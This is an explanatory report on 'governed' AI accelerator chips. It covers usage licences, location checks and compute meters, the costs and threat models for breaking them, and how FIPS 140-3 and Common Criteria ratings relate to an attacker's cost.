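# Estimating the cost and time needed to break governed AI chips

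## What is a governed AI chip, and what does its cost to break measure?

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator with a built-in mechanism that limits, records or reports how or where its owner uses it, even against the owner's wishes. AI accelerators are the specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand to train and run large AI models. They appeal to regulators because they are physical objects that come from a handful of firms, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in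 2024 and 2025.

In November 2026 negotiators in Congress were considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted an exported chip (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Much of the public argument has been about whether chipmakers can build this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, remembers Nvidia's private answer as "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

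Building the mechanism may be easier than making it resist attack. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that much of the required functionality is already widely used on commercial chips, but that makers do not typically design it to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand. One reason is that much chip security work has aimed to protect users' secrets from other people (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025), whereas the user of a governed chip may be the attacker.

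### Three mechanisms, and what breaking them means

A usage licence makes a chip stop or slow down unless an outside authority keeps renewing its permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed hardware design. It proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each with an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs the number with a private key and sends the result back. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance. Every operation uses some of the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the block halts the piece of logic it guards.

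Breaking a usage licence means getting useful computation out of the chip without valid permission. The attacker might corrupt the meter that counts down the allowance, disable the part that halts the chip, or steal the authority's signing key. A stolen key would unlock every chip that trusts it, without any tampering with the chips. In Petrie's main design, the blocks hold only a public key, so the chip contains no secret to extract. An attacker working on the silicon would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

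American law may not require this soon. Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting, but the Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, quotes text that bars interpreting the act as requiring a kill switch.

A location check does less, since it only estimates where the chip is. In the ping-based version, servers at known locations send the chip a message over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the servers time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent must come from a chip within 300 kilometres of the server. Internet traffic is slower than light and takes indirect routes, so the regulator has to estimate distance from typical delays at several servers. The Center for AI Safety puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and says that a software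 update is enough to add the function.

Breaking a location check means convincing the regulator that a chip is somewhere it is not. O'Gara and colleagues see little danger in slow replies, since a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as a bad sign. They worry more about fast replies, because a private line that beats ordinary internet traffic could make a chip look closer to a server than it is. An owner who read out the chip's private key could also have another device in an approved building answer for it. A smuggler could also simply not answer the check. A location check alone does not stop a chip from computing, so the regulator would learn only that the chip was not responding. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software able to locate its chips, but a smuggler could likewise avoid this check, since the customer installs the software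 and a smuggler presumably would not.

A compute meter counts clock cycles, arithmetic operations, memory transfers and energy use. The chip signs the totals, and an auditor can compare them with the developer's claims about, for instance, the size of a training run. The meter is broken if the signed record is false or incomplete. An attacker can attack the counter or the signing key, or split the work across several data centres so that the auditor never receives the accurate counts as one total. The H100 already has counters for many of these quantities. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest basis for a meter, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

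Ansari also rates how close each mechanism is to use. Software location checks need engineering but no fundamental research, while governance-grade meters and hardware off-switches lack working prototypes. Any current estimate of the cost to break either of the last two is therefore extrapolated from other hardware.

### How attackers get in, and what "tamper-proof" promises

Attacks on chips fall into four main kinds. Software attacks exploit mistakes in firmware or in the checking logic to change the chip's behaviour without touching the hardware. Side-channel attacks work out a secret from physical traces of a computation, such as its timing, power draw or radio emissions. Fault injection disturbs the chip, for example with a voltage spike or a laser, so that it makes an error that helps the attacker. Invasive attacks open the package and read or alter the silicon itself, with tools the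 semiconductor industry uses to find defects.

O'Gara and colleagues define four terms for how well hardware copes with physical tampering:

- Tamper-proof measures make tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker.
- Tamper-resistant measures push the cost beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, but not all.
- Tamper-evident measures do not prevent an attack, but they let an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply.
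- Tamper-responsive measures (the paper has "tamper-respondent") react to an attack that the hardware detects, for instance by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure.

Two of these definitions include the attacker's budget, so the same chip can be classified differently depending on which attackers are considered. A chip that is tamper-proof against every company in the world becomes only tamper-resistant once the relevant attackers include a state. Tamper-evidence works only if someone inspects the chip and the owner wants to avoid being caught.

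For that reason, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, choose the defence according to what it must guarantee. They propose giving each accelerator a monitoring processor and a secure enclosure. They think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what an owner has done. To hold the owner to a promise about the future, the enclosure must also disable the accelerator before an attacker gets past it.

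### Five quantities behind "the cost to break"

People ask what it costs to break a chip as though the answer were a price. At least five quantities are involved:

- The first-break cost, F, is all that the attacker spends until an attack has worked once: staff, equipment, sample chips and failed attempts.
- The per-chip cost, c, is what it takes to repeat the working attack on each further chip, including chips that the attacker destroys on the way.
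- The fleet size, N, is the number of chips that the attacker wants to unlock.
- The unlocked value, V, is what one unlocked chip is worth to the attacker beyond the cheapest other way of getting the same compute.
- The time to break is the time to the first working attack plus the time to repeat it over the fleet.

A single dollar figure for breaking a chip is misleading because the same figure can describe attacks that cost very different amounts to repeat. Suppose two attacks each cost $10 million to get working. One exploits a software flaw and costs almost nothing to repeat, while the other needs a laboratory to open every chip, at $20,000 apiece. Breaking ten chips would cost about $10 million with the first attack and $10.2 million with the second. Breaking 10,000 chips would cost about $10 million with the first and $210 million with the second.

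A cost in money also doesn't show how long the attack takes. If the laboratory in the second case can process five chips a day, it will need about five and a half years for the 10,000 chips, and by then newer accelerators will have overtaken many of them. More laboratories would shorten the wait, if the attacker can find the machines and the people to run them. According to Petrie and Aarne, whether a hardware attack scales depends on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each modification takes. The success rate and money go into c, while equipment and time mostly go into the time to break.

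Whether $210 million is a lot depends on V, which can be far below the price of a chip. If an attacker can rent the same computing power abroad or buy smuggled chips without a lock, breaking the lock is worth only what it saves over those options. Petrie and Aarne require only that circumventing their system cost more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. By that test, a cheap lock might pass on a chip that few people badly want to unlock, while even an excellent lock might fail if attackers had no other source of compute.

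### Stealing a secret and unlocking compute

Whether F or c matters more depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret that a chip protects, such as the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained model), may need only one chip. N is then 1, c hardly matters, and the cost should be compared with the value of the secret. An attacker who wants computing power needs many chips. Petrie and Aarne put the number at thousands or millions of accelerators for an attacker trying to escape a licensing scheme, and the stated aim of Petrie's off-switch is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

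A chip can therefore be poor at protecting the model weights stored on it and still be decent at preventing unauthorised use on a large scale. An attack that costs $5 million and ruins nine chips in ten would be cheap for a thief who wants valuable weights and has ten chips to try, but it would be useless for equipping a data centre.

The two goals coincide when the secret is a key to other chips. Ross Anderson compares two kinds of smartcard in the *Tamper Resistance* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. Pay-TV cards often shared one universal key, so pirates who broke one card could make counterfeits in quantity, whereas a thief who breaks into a bank card can loot only that account. A governed chip could resemble either card, depending on which keys its designers store on it.

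### Who the attackers are

Petrie and Aarne's appendix on threat models describes four situations. It gives an idea of staffing for the first three but no dollar budgets.

A company that cheats on domestic rules must do so secretly. Every employee who knows is a possible whistleblower, so according to the appendix, the company would probably rely on a few trusted people. They would look for software flaws that they could plausibly deny knowing about, or tamper with a few chips that the company could report as lost. The company may have plenty of money, but it cannot spend much of it unnoticed. The appendix also cites Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in rigging cars to pass emissions tests, which suggests that a somewhat larger group can cheat in secret.

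When an outsider tries to steal model weights, the owner of the chips is the victim and defends them. Breaking into one device may be enough, perhaps in a data centre that serves models to customers, and perhaps with the help of a rogue employee. The attacker has to stay hidden from the owner at least until the weights are out, and has to get past guards and cameras that a cheating owner could switch off. The appendix does not specify a level of resources for this attacker.

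A state that cheats covertly on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists with advanced tools, and espionage agencies are used to keeping such work secret. If the state helped design or manufacture the chips, it could also have planted a subtle weakness in advance. The risk that random inspections or foreign intelligence will expose the effort restrains it. Neither F nor c includes this risk, which rises with N because each physically altered chip is one more that an inspector might pick.

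Once a state decides to break a treaty openly, that restraint no longer applies, and tamper-evident seals don't deter it. In the appendix's hypothetical scenario, thousands of technical experts search for flaws. The state's only remaining obstacles to using its fleet are the money and time required and the chips spoiled in the attempt.

Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to break governed chips in large numbers. Ansari argues that invasive attacks do not scale, and that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable actors. Petrie and Aarne think a state that found a weakness in the hardware could set up a systematic process for disabling the mechanism on many accelerators. Ansari's case is strongest if every chip needs skilled work at a microscope, and weaker if the first break reveals a shortcut that technicians can repeat.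 The disagreement is about c, for which neither side gives a figure.

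## What does a FIPS 140-3 level tell you about an attacker's cost?

A measurement of c would make the argument over it easier to settle, but FIPS 140-3 security certificates don't provide one. FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that hold keys and carry out encryption inside a defined boundary. It has four security levels. A module's level shows which defences it has, but not how much it would cost to get past them. Petrie and Aarne use the top level to identify the best protective enclosures on sale.

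### What the certificate covers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes FIPS 140-3 as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), which is only a few pages long. Most of the technical content is in two international standards that it references, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. NIST adjusts the details in its own supplements.

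To get a certificate, a vendor has an independent, accredited laboratory test its module. The laboratory reports to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the programme decides whether to validate the module. US agencies can use a validated module to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Physical security is only one of the eleven areas that the requirements cover, along with others such as authentication, key management and self-tests.

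The text names hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers. It says the main goal of security design is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it, but it gives no figure for either. The closest it comes is a passage on its history, which says the working group behind the first version, published in 1994, had in mind data ranging from low-value administrative records to million-dollar funds transfers and data that protects lives. These are examples of what a module might protect, and the text doesn't tie any of them to a particular level. It also warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

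### The physical requirements, level by level

*Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), an introduction to FIPS 140-3 by the chipmaker AMD, summarises the standard's physical requirements. Each level adds to the requirements of the level below.

| Level | Physical protection | Abnormal temperature or voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | No requirement |
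| 2 | Evidence of tampering, and a covering that hides the internal workings | No requirement |
| 3 | A strong or hard enclosure, numbered or otherwise identifiable seals, resistance to probing through openings, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover or door | Built-in protection, or a laboratory test |
| 4 | Detection of tampering anywhere on the enclosure, followed by erasure of keys | Built-in protection, plus defences against deliberately induced faults |

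Level 1 does almost nothing to stop someone who has the device. Level 2 seals only show evidence of tampering, so they depend on inspections. The larger change comes between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 module has to respond when someone opens a cover, but an attacker who goes through the enclosure wall may face only hard material. Level 4 requires sensors around the whole module, which probably raises c as well as F, because the attacker has to get past a working sensor envelope on every unit.

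The temperature and voltage rules help guard against fault injection. A module with built-in protection detects abnormal temperatures or voltages and either shuts down or erases its keys. At Level 3, the vendor can instead have the laboratory test the module outside its normal range and confirm that it remains secure.

The standard also classifies hardware by its construction. A module can be a single chip, several chips on something like a plug-in card, or several chips in a case of their own, such as a router. Under FIPS 140-2, the previous version, Level 4 modules with several chips needed an envelope that detected tampering and erased keys, whereas a single chip could qualify with a hard, opaque coating that would probably wreck the chip if anyone removed it. A single chip could therefore be rated Level 4 without sensors around it. AMD points out that the company building the finished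 product has to supply the coatings and enclosures, so buying a well-designed chip isn't enough to get the physical rating.

The standard covers side-channel attacks separately, under "non-invasive security", which NIST describes as the main addition in FIPS 140-3. The previous version left them to a catch-all area called "mitigation of other attacks", which vendors could mark as not applicable. IBM (2023) did so for its 4770 security card, which still received an overall Level 4. The card may resist side-channel attacks very well, but its rating is not evidence that it does.

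ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), the third edition of ISO/IEC 19790, adds an annex on secure development and manufacturing. It also brings ISO/IEC 17825, a separate standard for testing defences against non-invasive attacks, into one of its annexes. These changes do not automatically apply to American certificates, because FIPS 140-3 is built on the 2012 edition, as corrected in 2015, and NIST lists that version among the standard's governing documents. One clause of FIPS 140-3 refers to the latest edition, but NIST substitutes its own supplement for the annex on non-invasive attacks. A buyer who cares about side channels therefore has to check which tests the laboratory ran.

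### What the laboratory checks

*FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out NIST's changes to the international test procedures. For a hard enclosure at Level 3 or 4, the tester checks its hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures the vendor intends for operation, storage or shipping. To test erasure, the tester gives the command, then tries to use each key that was in the module to confirm that none still works. The tester must also confirm that erasure happens too quickly for an attacker to get the keys first.

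FIPS 140-3 testing is careful. The laboratory has to describe its methods and results rather than just answer yes or no. If a vendor's explanation leaves any doubt, the burden of proof is on the vendor. The vendor must also list publicly known vulnerabilities associated with the module and explain how it has dealt with the relevant ones.

But the tests check whether a required feature is present and behaves as the vendor says it does, not how long a skilled team would need to defeat it. Two envelopes could both pass at Level 4 if they had the required sensors and erased their keys when the tester set the sensors off, even if one would take such a team a week to defeat and the other a year. NIST calls the levels "qualitative", and none of them specifies a sum of money, a number of hours or an attacker's budget. A certificate therefore gives no value for F, for c or for the time to break.

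A level can still help compare versions of one design. The basic hardware and software of IBM's 4758 card received the world's first Level 4 validation in November 1998 (IBM, 2000). IBM then introduced a version with weaker tamper detection, which received Level 3. The Level 4 version was presumably harder to attack physically, but the ratings don't measure how much harder. Levels are less reliable for comparing different makers' products, since a well-built Level 3 device might cost more to break than a mediocre Level 4 one.

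### One overall level can hide the physical one

A module's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any applicable area. A module with excellent physical protection can therefore have a lower overall level because of another area, such as authentication.

Two old certificates show that versions of the IBM 4758 with different physical security were both rated Level 3 overall. One version had Level 4 physical security, according to a record kept by Cryptsoft (2000). For the other, Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* (2000) lists Level 3 in physical security and Level 4 in eight other areas, from software security to key management. A buyer who read only the overall level would not learn that the two are quite different targets for an attacker with a laboratory.

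Current products can still have different overall and physical-security levels. In NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which shows modules awaiting validation, Apple labels the hardware that stores keys on its chips as security level 2 with physical level 3. A rule for governed chips would do better to require specific levels for physical and non-invasive security than an overall level.

### Which Level 4 devices exist, and how strong are they?

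In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the maximum rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken the older IBM 4758. Petrie and Aarne also found little public information about how these devices resist tampering, because hardware makers commonly keep such details secret.

The lack of a public break is weak evidence of a high cost. An intelligence agency that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret, and outside researchers have little to work from when the design is secret. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably get through the best current enclosures, but they find the cost of breaking into each further device hard to estimate. So c is unknown even for the best-protected commercial hardware.

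IBM's 4770, for example, is a server card with a battery that keeps its protected memory powered. IBM's security policy gives it Level 4 in every area that applies. The policy describes the card as retaining its secrets "despite foreseeable physical or logical attacks", which leaves open how much effort counts as foreseeable. The certificate also applies only to fixed combinations of hardware and firmware. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) lists two firmware versions for the card and records an update to the certificate in March 2025. A governed chip whose rules changed through regular firmware updates would need a certificate update each time, or would soon be running code that no laboratory had tested.

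NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which agencies could use modules with FIPS 140-2 certificates like these in new systems, after which the certificates move to a historical list. NIST's *Certificate #4079* (2021), for IBM's earlier 4769 card at Level 4, is already marked as historical for this reason. NIST says that agencies should not use the historical list to make procurement decisions. The change concerns which version of the rules a laboratory applied, and it did not make the cards easier to break.

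Replacements were going through FIPS 140-3 validation on 30 November 2026. Two versions of the IBM 4770 were under review, and a module from the security company Utimaco was at the stage where the laboratory answers the reviewers' comments. The list does not give their levels, but Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* confirms that the company is seeking Level 4. The same page recommends Level 4 for users who face states with substantial resources. It also says that the company's product "makes physical security irrelevant", but nothing in the standard supports a claim that strong.

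One Intel module spent 250 days in the queue before its review began and took 341 days in all to reach the final stage, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that tracks certification records.

### What Level 4 would do for an AI accelerator

Level 4 modules are designed to protect secrets by erasing them when they detect an intrusion. That would be enough for some governed chips. A location check or a compute meter depends on a private signing key, and once that key is erased, the chip can no longer sign replies or records. If the enclosure also protects model weights, erasing their encryption keys prevents a thief from reading them.

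A usage licence is different, because the attacker wants the computing power itself. The circuits that multiply matrices work without any secret, so an enclosure could detect the attacker and erase every key as designed, but still leave a working accelerator. Petrie's off-switch would not contain a secret to erase.

A manufacturer can design a device so that erasure also disables it. In the installation manual for the 4769, IBM tells owners not to remove battery power, since this wipes the protected memory and leaves the card "permanently inoperable". An accelerator could work the same way if it needed encrypted firmware to run and tampering destroyed the decryption key. Petrie and Aarne see a serious weakness in that approach. An attacker who obtained one readable copy of the firmware could use it on every captured chip, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The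 cost of getting that copy would go into F, and c might then fall close to the cost of opening the enclosure.

They therefore also consider ways to damage the accelerator itself:

- Capacitors could release a destructive voltage into the chip. This needs no change to the main chip, so a manufacturer could add it to existing designs.
- Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently when they receive a high voltage, could spoil the chip's configuration. Thousands or millions of them would have to be part of the chip from the start.
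- A small amount of reactive material on the chip's surface could burn out critical parts. Petrie and Aarne call this the more experimental option.

FIPS 140-3 requires none of these, and a Level 4 certificate would not show that they worked. They would also make a false alarm more expensive than it is for a security card, because a faulty sensor could destroy an accelerator, and an AI data centre has thousands of them.

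#### Getting heat and data through the envelope

An accelerator is also much harder to wrap than a security card because it gives off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. If the envelope sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If it also goes around the cooling plate, air or liquid has to pass through it, and each opening is a possible way in for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest that air could flow through a metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip, while radio sensors watch for changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a sealed loop inside the envelope that transfers its heat to a second loop at the boundary. Engineers would still have to develop these ideas, and the Level 4 cards already on sale do not show that they would work at 1,200 watts.

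Data has to cross the boundary too. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second with the rest of the server over PCIe. An attacker could read or alter this traffic outside the envelope unless the chip encrypted it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and the PCIe traffic about 0.5%. Encrypting everything between the processor and its memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the envelope. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce this overhead.

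A manufacturer could avoid some of the engineering by sealing a whole tray or rack of accelerators in one enclosure, instead of fitting an enclosure tightly around each chip. But parts fail, and technicians could not open the enclosure to replace them without undermining its purpose. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, which suits some network layouts better than others.

The larger enclosure also changes c, because the attacker needs to get through only one boundary to reach many chips. Suppose defeating an enclosure costs $200,000, whatever its size. Then c is $200,000 if the enclosure holds one accelerator and about $2,800 if it holds a rack of 72, even though both enclosures could have the same FIPS level.

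### Certified parts in AI servers

Parts of AI servers go through FIPS validation. The modules under review at the end of November 2026 included solid-state drives from Samsung and Solidigm and a Microsoft cryptographic library for data processing units, which are chips that handle a server's networking and storage. Amazon has also put parts of its Nitro server hardware into testing. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists a Nitro networking module and a storage encryption engine. None of the 172 entries NIST displayed came from Nvidia or named an AI accelerator, although NIST withheld nine others and the list leaves out modules that have already finished.

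Even a certificate that named an accelerator might cover only part of the chip. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* include guidance on "sub-chip" modules, where the certified boundary encloses only one block of a larger chip. Samsung and Kioxia both have such modules in the validation queue. An accelerator maker could truthfully advertise a validated encryption block even if the circuit that enforces a usage licence were outside the boundary, where FIPS testers would have no reason to examine it.

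## How does Common Criteria turn an attack into a score?

A FIPS laboratory checks that a product's defences are present and work. Under Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the laboratory also tries to break the product. It scores an attack by the time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment the attack requires, and the total is called the attack potential. This is the certification measure closest to F and c, but it is in points rather than money.

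An evaluation starts from a security target, a document in which the vendor identifies the exact product and describes the security it is supposed to provide. An evaluation laboratory tests the product against that document. A certification body issues the certificate and keeps the laboratories consistent with one another. PSA Certified (2024), a related scheme for chips in connected devices, defines these three terms in much the same way.

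As under FIPS, the certificate covers only what the vendor puts in scope, which the vendor does here through the security target. Buyers in Europe can at least check the scope, because EU rules now require ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish the security target for every certificate issued under the EU's Common Criteria scheme.

### Why the EAL number can mislead

Vendors often advertise an evaluation assurance level, or EAL, from 1 to 7. Common Criteria (2022) defines an EAL as a package of requirements that covers design documents, the development process, functional testing and other areas. Only one part of the package, the vulnerability analysis called AVA_VAN, sets how strong an attacker the product has to resist. EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and EAL6 includes AVA_VAN.5, the highest AVA_VAN level.

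Vendors can also "augment" a package by replacing one component with a tougher one. A chip with EAL4 augmented by AVA_VAN.5 has faced stronger attacks than a chip with plain EAL5, even though its EAL number is lower. Plain EAL5 mostly adds more rigorous design documentation to EAL4. A rule for governed chips should therefore name the AVA_VAN level.

The evaluation method published by Common Criteria (2022) makes AVA_VAN.5, the top rating, a pass-or-fail test. A product fails if an attacker with High attack potential or less could exploit any vulnerability in it. Evaluators don't have to look for attacks that require more than High attack potential. If they find one anyway, they report it as a "residual vulnerability" and the product can still pass.

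### The rating table

For smartcards and similar devices, the EU scheme uses ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Version 2 of that document is based on the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which the smartcard industry helped to write.

The table scores an attack in two phases. Identification covers working out the attack and showing once that it succeeds, and is assumed to produce a script with step-by-step instructions. Exploitation means repeating the attack on another sample using that script. Identification corresponds roughly to F and exploitation to c.

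ENISA assumes that a different attacker, who has the full script, repeats the attack. It calls this the worst case because rival criminal groups might not share what they know. But sharing would be normal within a state's own programme.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
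| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (exceptional) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive (only certain teams at the maker) | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (teams with a strict need to know) | 6 | 5 |
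| | Critical+ (a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several bespoke types | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not required | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
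| | Critical | 9 | – |

Evaluators add up both columns. If they judge a factor "not practical", meaning the attack would be no use to an attacker, the product counts as having High resistance to that attack.

How long an attack can take and still be practical depends on the setting. In one of ENISA's examples, a card holds only its own keys, and the system deactivates them within days of someone reporting the card lost, so an attack that takes a week is useless. The example does not apply to a governed chip, because an owner who is attacking the chip will not report it. Where evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, which is about how long it takes a new generation of cards to replace the old one.

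**Expertise and knowledge.** An expert can devise new attacks, adapt complex ones, or run a machine that can't be learned from a manual alone. A proficient person can follow an existing procedure on off-the-shelf equipment. Points for knowledge depend on how closely the maker guards the information.

**Samples.** An attacker may need many samples because the attack destroys some of them or works only some of the time. Evaluators are supposed to consider how costly samples are to get, but the table assigns points by the number of samples. This suits bank cards better than AI accelerators. If an accelerator cost €30,000, an attacker who ruined nine would lose €270,000, but the table would add no points to the score.

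The number of samples also has an upper limit, which depends on *n*, the number of units the maker expects to build. An attack that reaches the limit is rated "not practical". The limit is the lower of 2,000 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²) for identification, and the lower of 500 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³) for exploitation. For a product with 20,000 units, ENISA calculates limits of 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. For a chip made by the million, the fixed limits of 2,000 and 500 apply.

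**Equipment.** The main test is what a tool costs to buy, new or refurbished:

| Purchase price | Rating | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Standard | Basic oscilloscope, high-end graphics card |
| €10,000 to €200,000 | Specialised | High-end laser workstation, low-end electron microscope |
| Over €200,000 | Bespoke | High-end electron microscope, chip reverse-engineering workstation |

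These prices are for individual tools or workstations, and ENISA warns that they are not the cost of an attack. Evaluators also consider availability, and may lower the rating of an expensive machine if attackers can rent it.

**Open samples** are units on which the laboratory can run its own test software or switch off some protections. They make weak spots much quicker to find. A real attacker would have to steal one or get it from an insider, so the table assigns as many as 9 points for using one, depending on how tightly the maker controls them. The laboratory scores the attack once with the open sample and once without it, and the lower total normally counts.

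The total determines which attackers the product resists:

| Points | Resists attackers with | AVA_VAN level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

A product's score is that of the easiest attack found. If a laboratory finds one attack worth 40 points and another worth 22, the product scores 22.

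### A 22-point attack

Suppose an expert spends six weeks working out an attack on a chip, using public information, a handful of samples and a workstation that costs €100,000. A proficient technician with the same kind of workstation can then repeat it on another chip in an afternoon. The score, which is an illustration and not an official rating of any product, would be:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
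|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **13** | **9** |

The sum is 22, below the 31 points needed for AVA_VAN.5. If this were the easiest attack, the chip could still pass AVA_VAN.3, the level in a plain EAL4 package.

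Making the attack slower to discover adds little toward the missing nine points. If the expert needed three years instead of six weeks, F would be many times higher, but the score would rise by one point at most. Making the attack slower to repeat adds more, since the score would rise by 5 if each further chip took over a month. If both phases also needed bespoke equipment, the score would rise by another 4 and just reach 31.

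The points also don't convert neatly into c, because the 4 exploitation points for equipment are the same however many chips the workstation is used on. A €100,000 workstation adds €100 to the cost of each chip if the attacker opens 1,000 of them, but the full €100,000 if the attacker opens only one.

A bigger problem for governed chips is that the total doesn't show how the effort divides between the two phases. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) includes a worked example of a design flaw in how a chip checks its software at start-up. An expert needs up to a week and some restricted documents to find the flaw, which gives 10 points for identification. A layman with standard equipment can then exploit the flaw on any device within an hour, which adds 2 points for a total of 12.

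Now suppose a similar flaw were much harder to find, requiring experts in several fields (7 points), over a month (5), restricted documents (2), up to 30 samples (1) and bespoke equipment (5). Identification now scores 20 and exploitation still scores 2, so the total is 22, the same as for the technician's attack. But the technician's attack takes a trained person and a workstation for every chip, while this one takes almost nothing per chip once the flaw is found. (If identification reveals a master key that all the chips share, exploitation scores zero.) Anyone assessing a fleet of governed chips would therefore need to see the two subtotals as well as the total.

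### Three months of testing

Under ENISA's guidance, testing a new chip from scratch for AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months, on top of the earlier vulnerability analysis. Testing a product built on an already certified chip should take one to three person-months. Laboratories can depart from these figures if they explain why to the certification body. Three person-months is about 60 working days for one person, and would take a team of 100 specialists less than a day.

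A laboratory cannot carry out every attack that it scores. ENISA says that evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, but the scoring table has a row for attacks that take more than four months. Evaluators therefore extrapolate from partial results. If an experiment reveals part of a key, for instance, they work out how an attacker would get the rest and how long that would take. They also often estimate the exploitation phase instead of performing it. With open samples, they can measure how much information leaks when some protections are off, then calculate how many measurements an attacker would need with those protections on.

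The laboratory can award the extra points for an attack of over four months only if it has measurements or analysis that show how the time scales up. ENISA rules out intuition and lucky successes as evidence. If the developer disputes an extrapolation, the laboratory has to do more testing, and it cannot take the time from other planned attacks.

The developer can challenge any of the points before certification. The laboratory explains its scores, and the two sides discuss them with the certification body. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. The score is therefore partly a negotiated judgement, and the developer has an interest in a higher one because it makes the product look harder to break. The main protection against inflated scores is the certification body's final say, and it helps that this body sees ratings from several laboratories.

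### Other ways to score the same attack

The smartcard table is a specialised version of the general Common Criteria method. The general method gives one set of points to the whole attack instead of scoring identification and exploitation separately. It scores the "window of opportunity" instead of access to samples, and this also reflects how long the attacker needs access to the product and how likely that access is to be detected. An owner with chips in a private data centre can work on them for as long as needed with little risk of detection.

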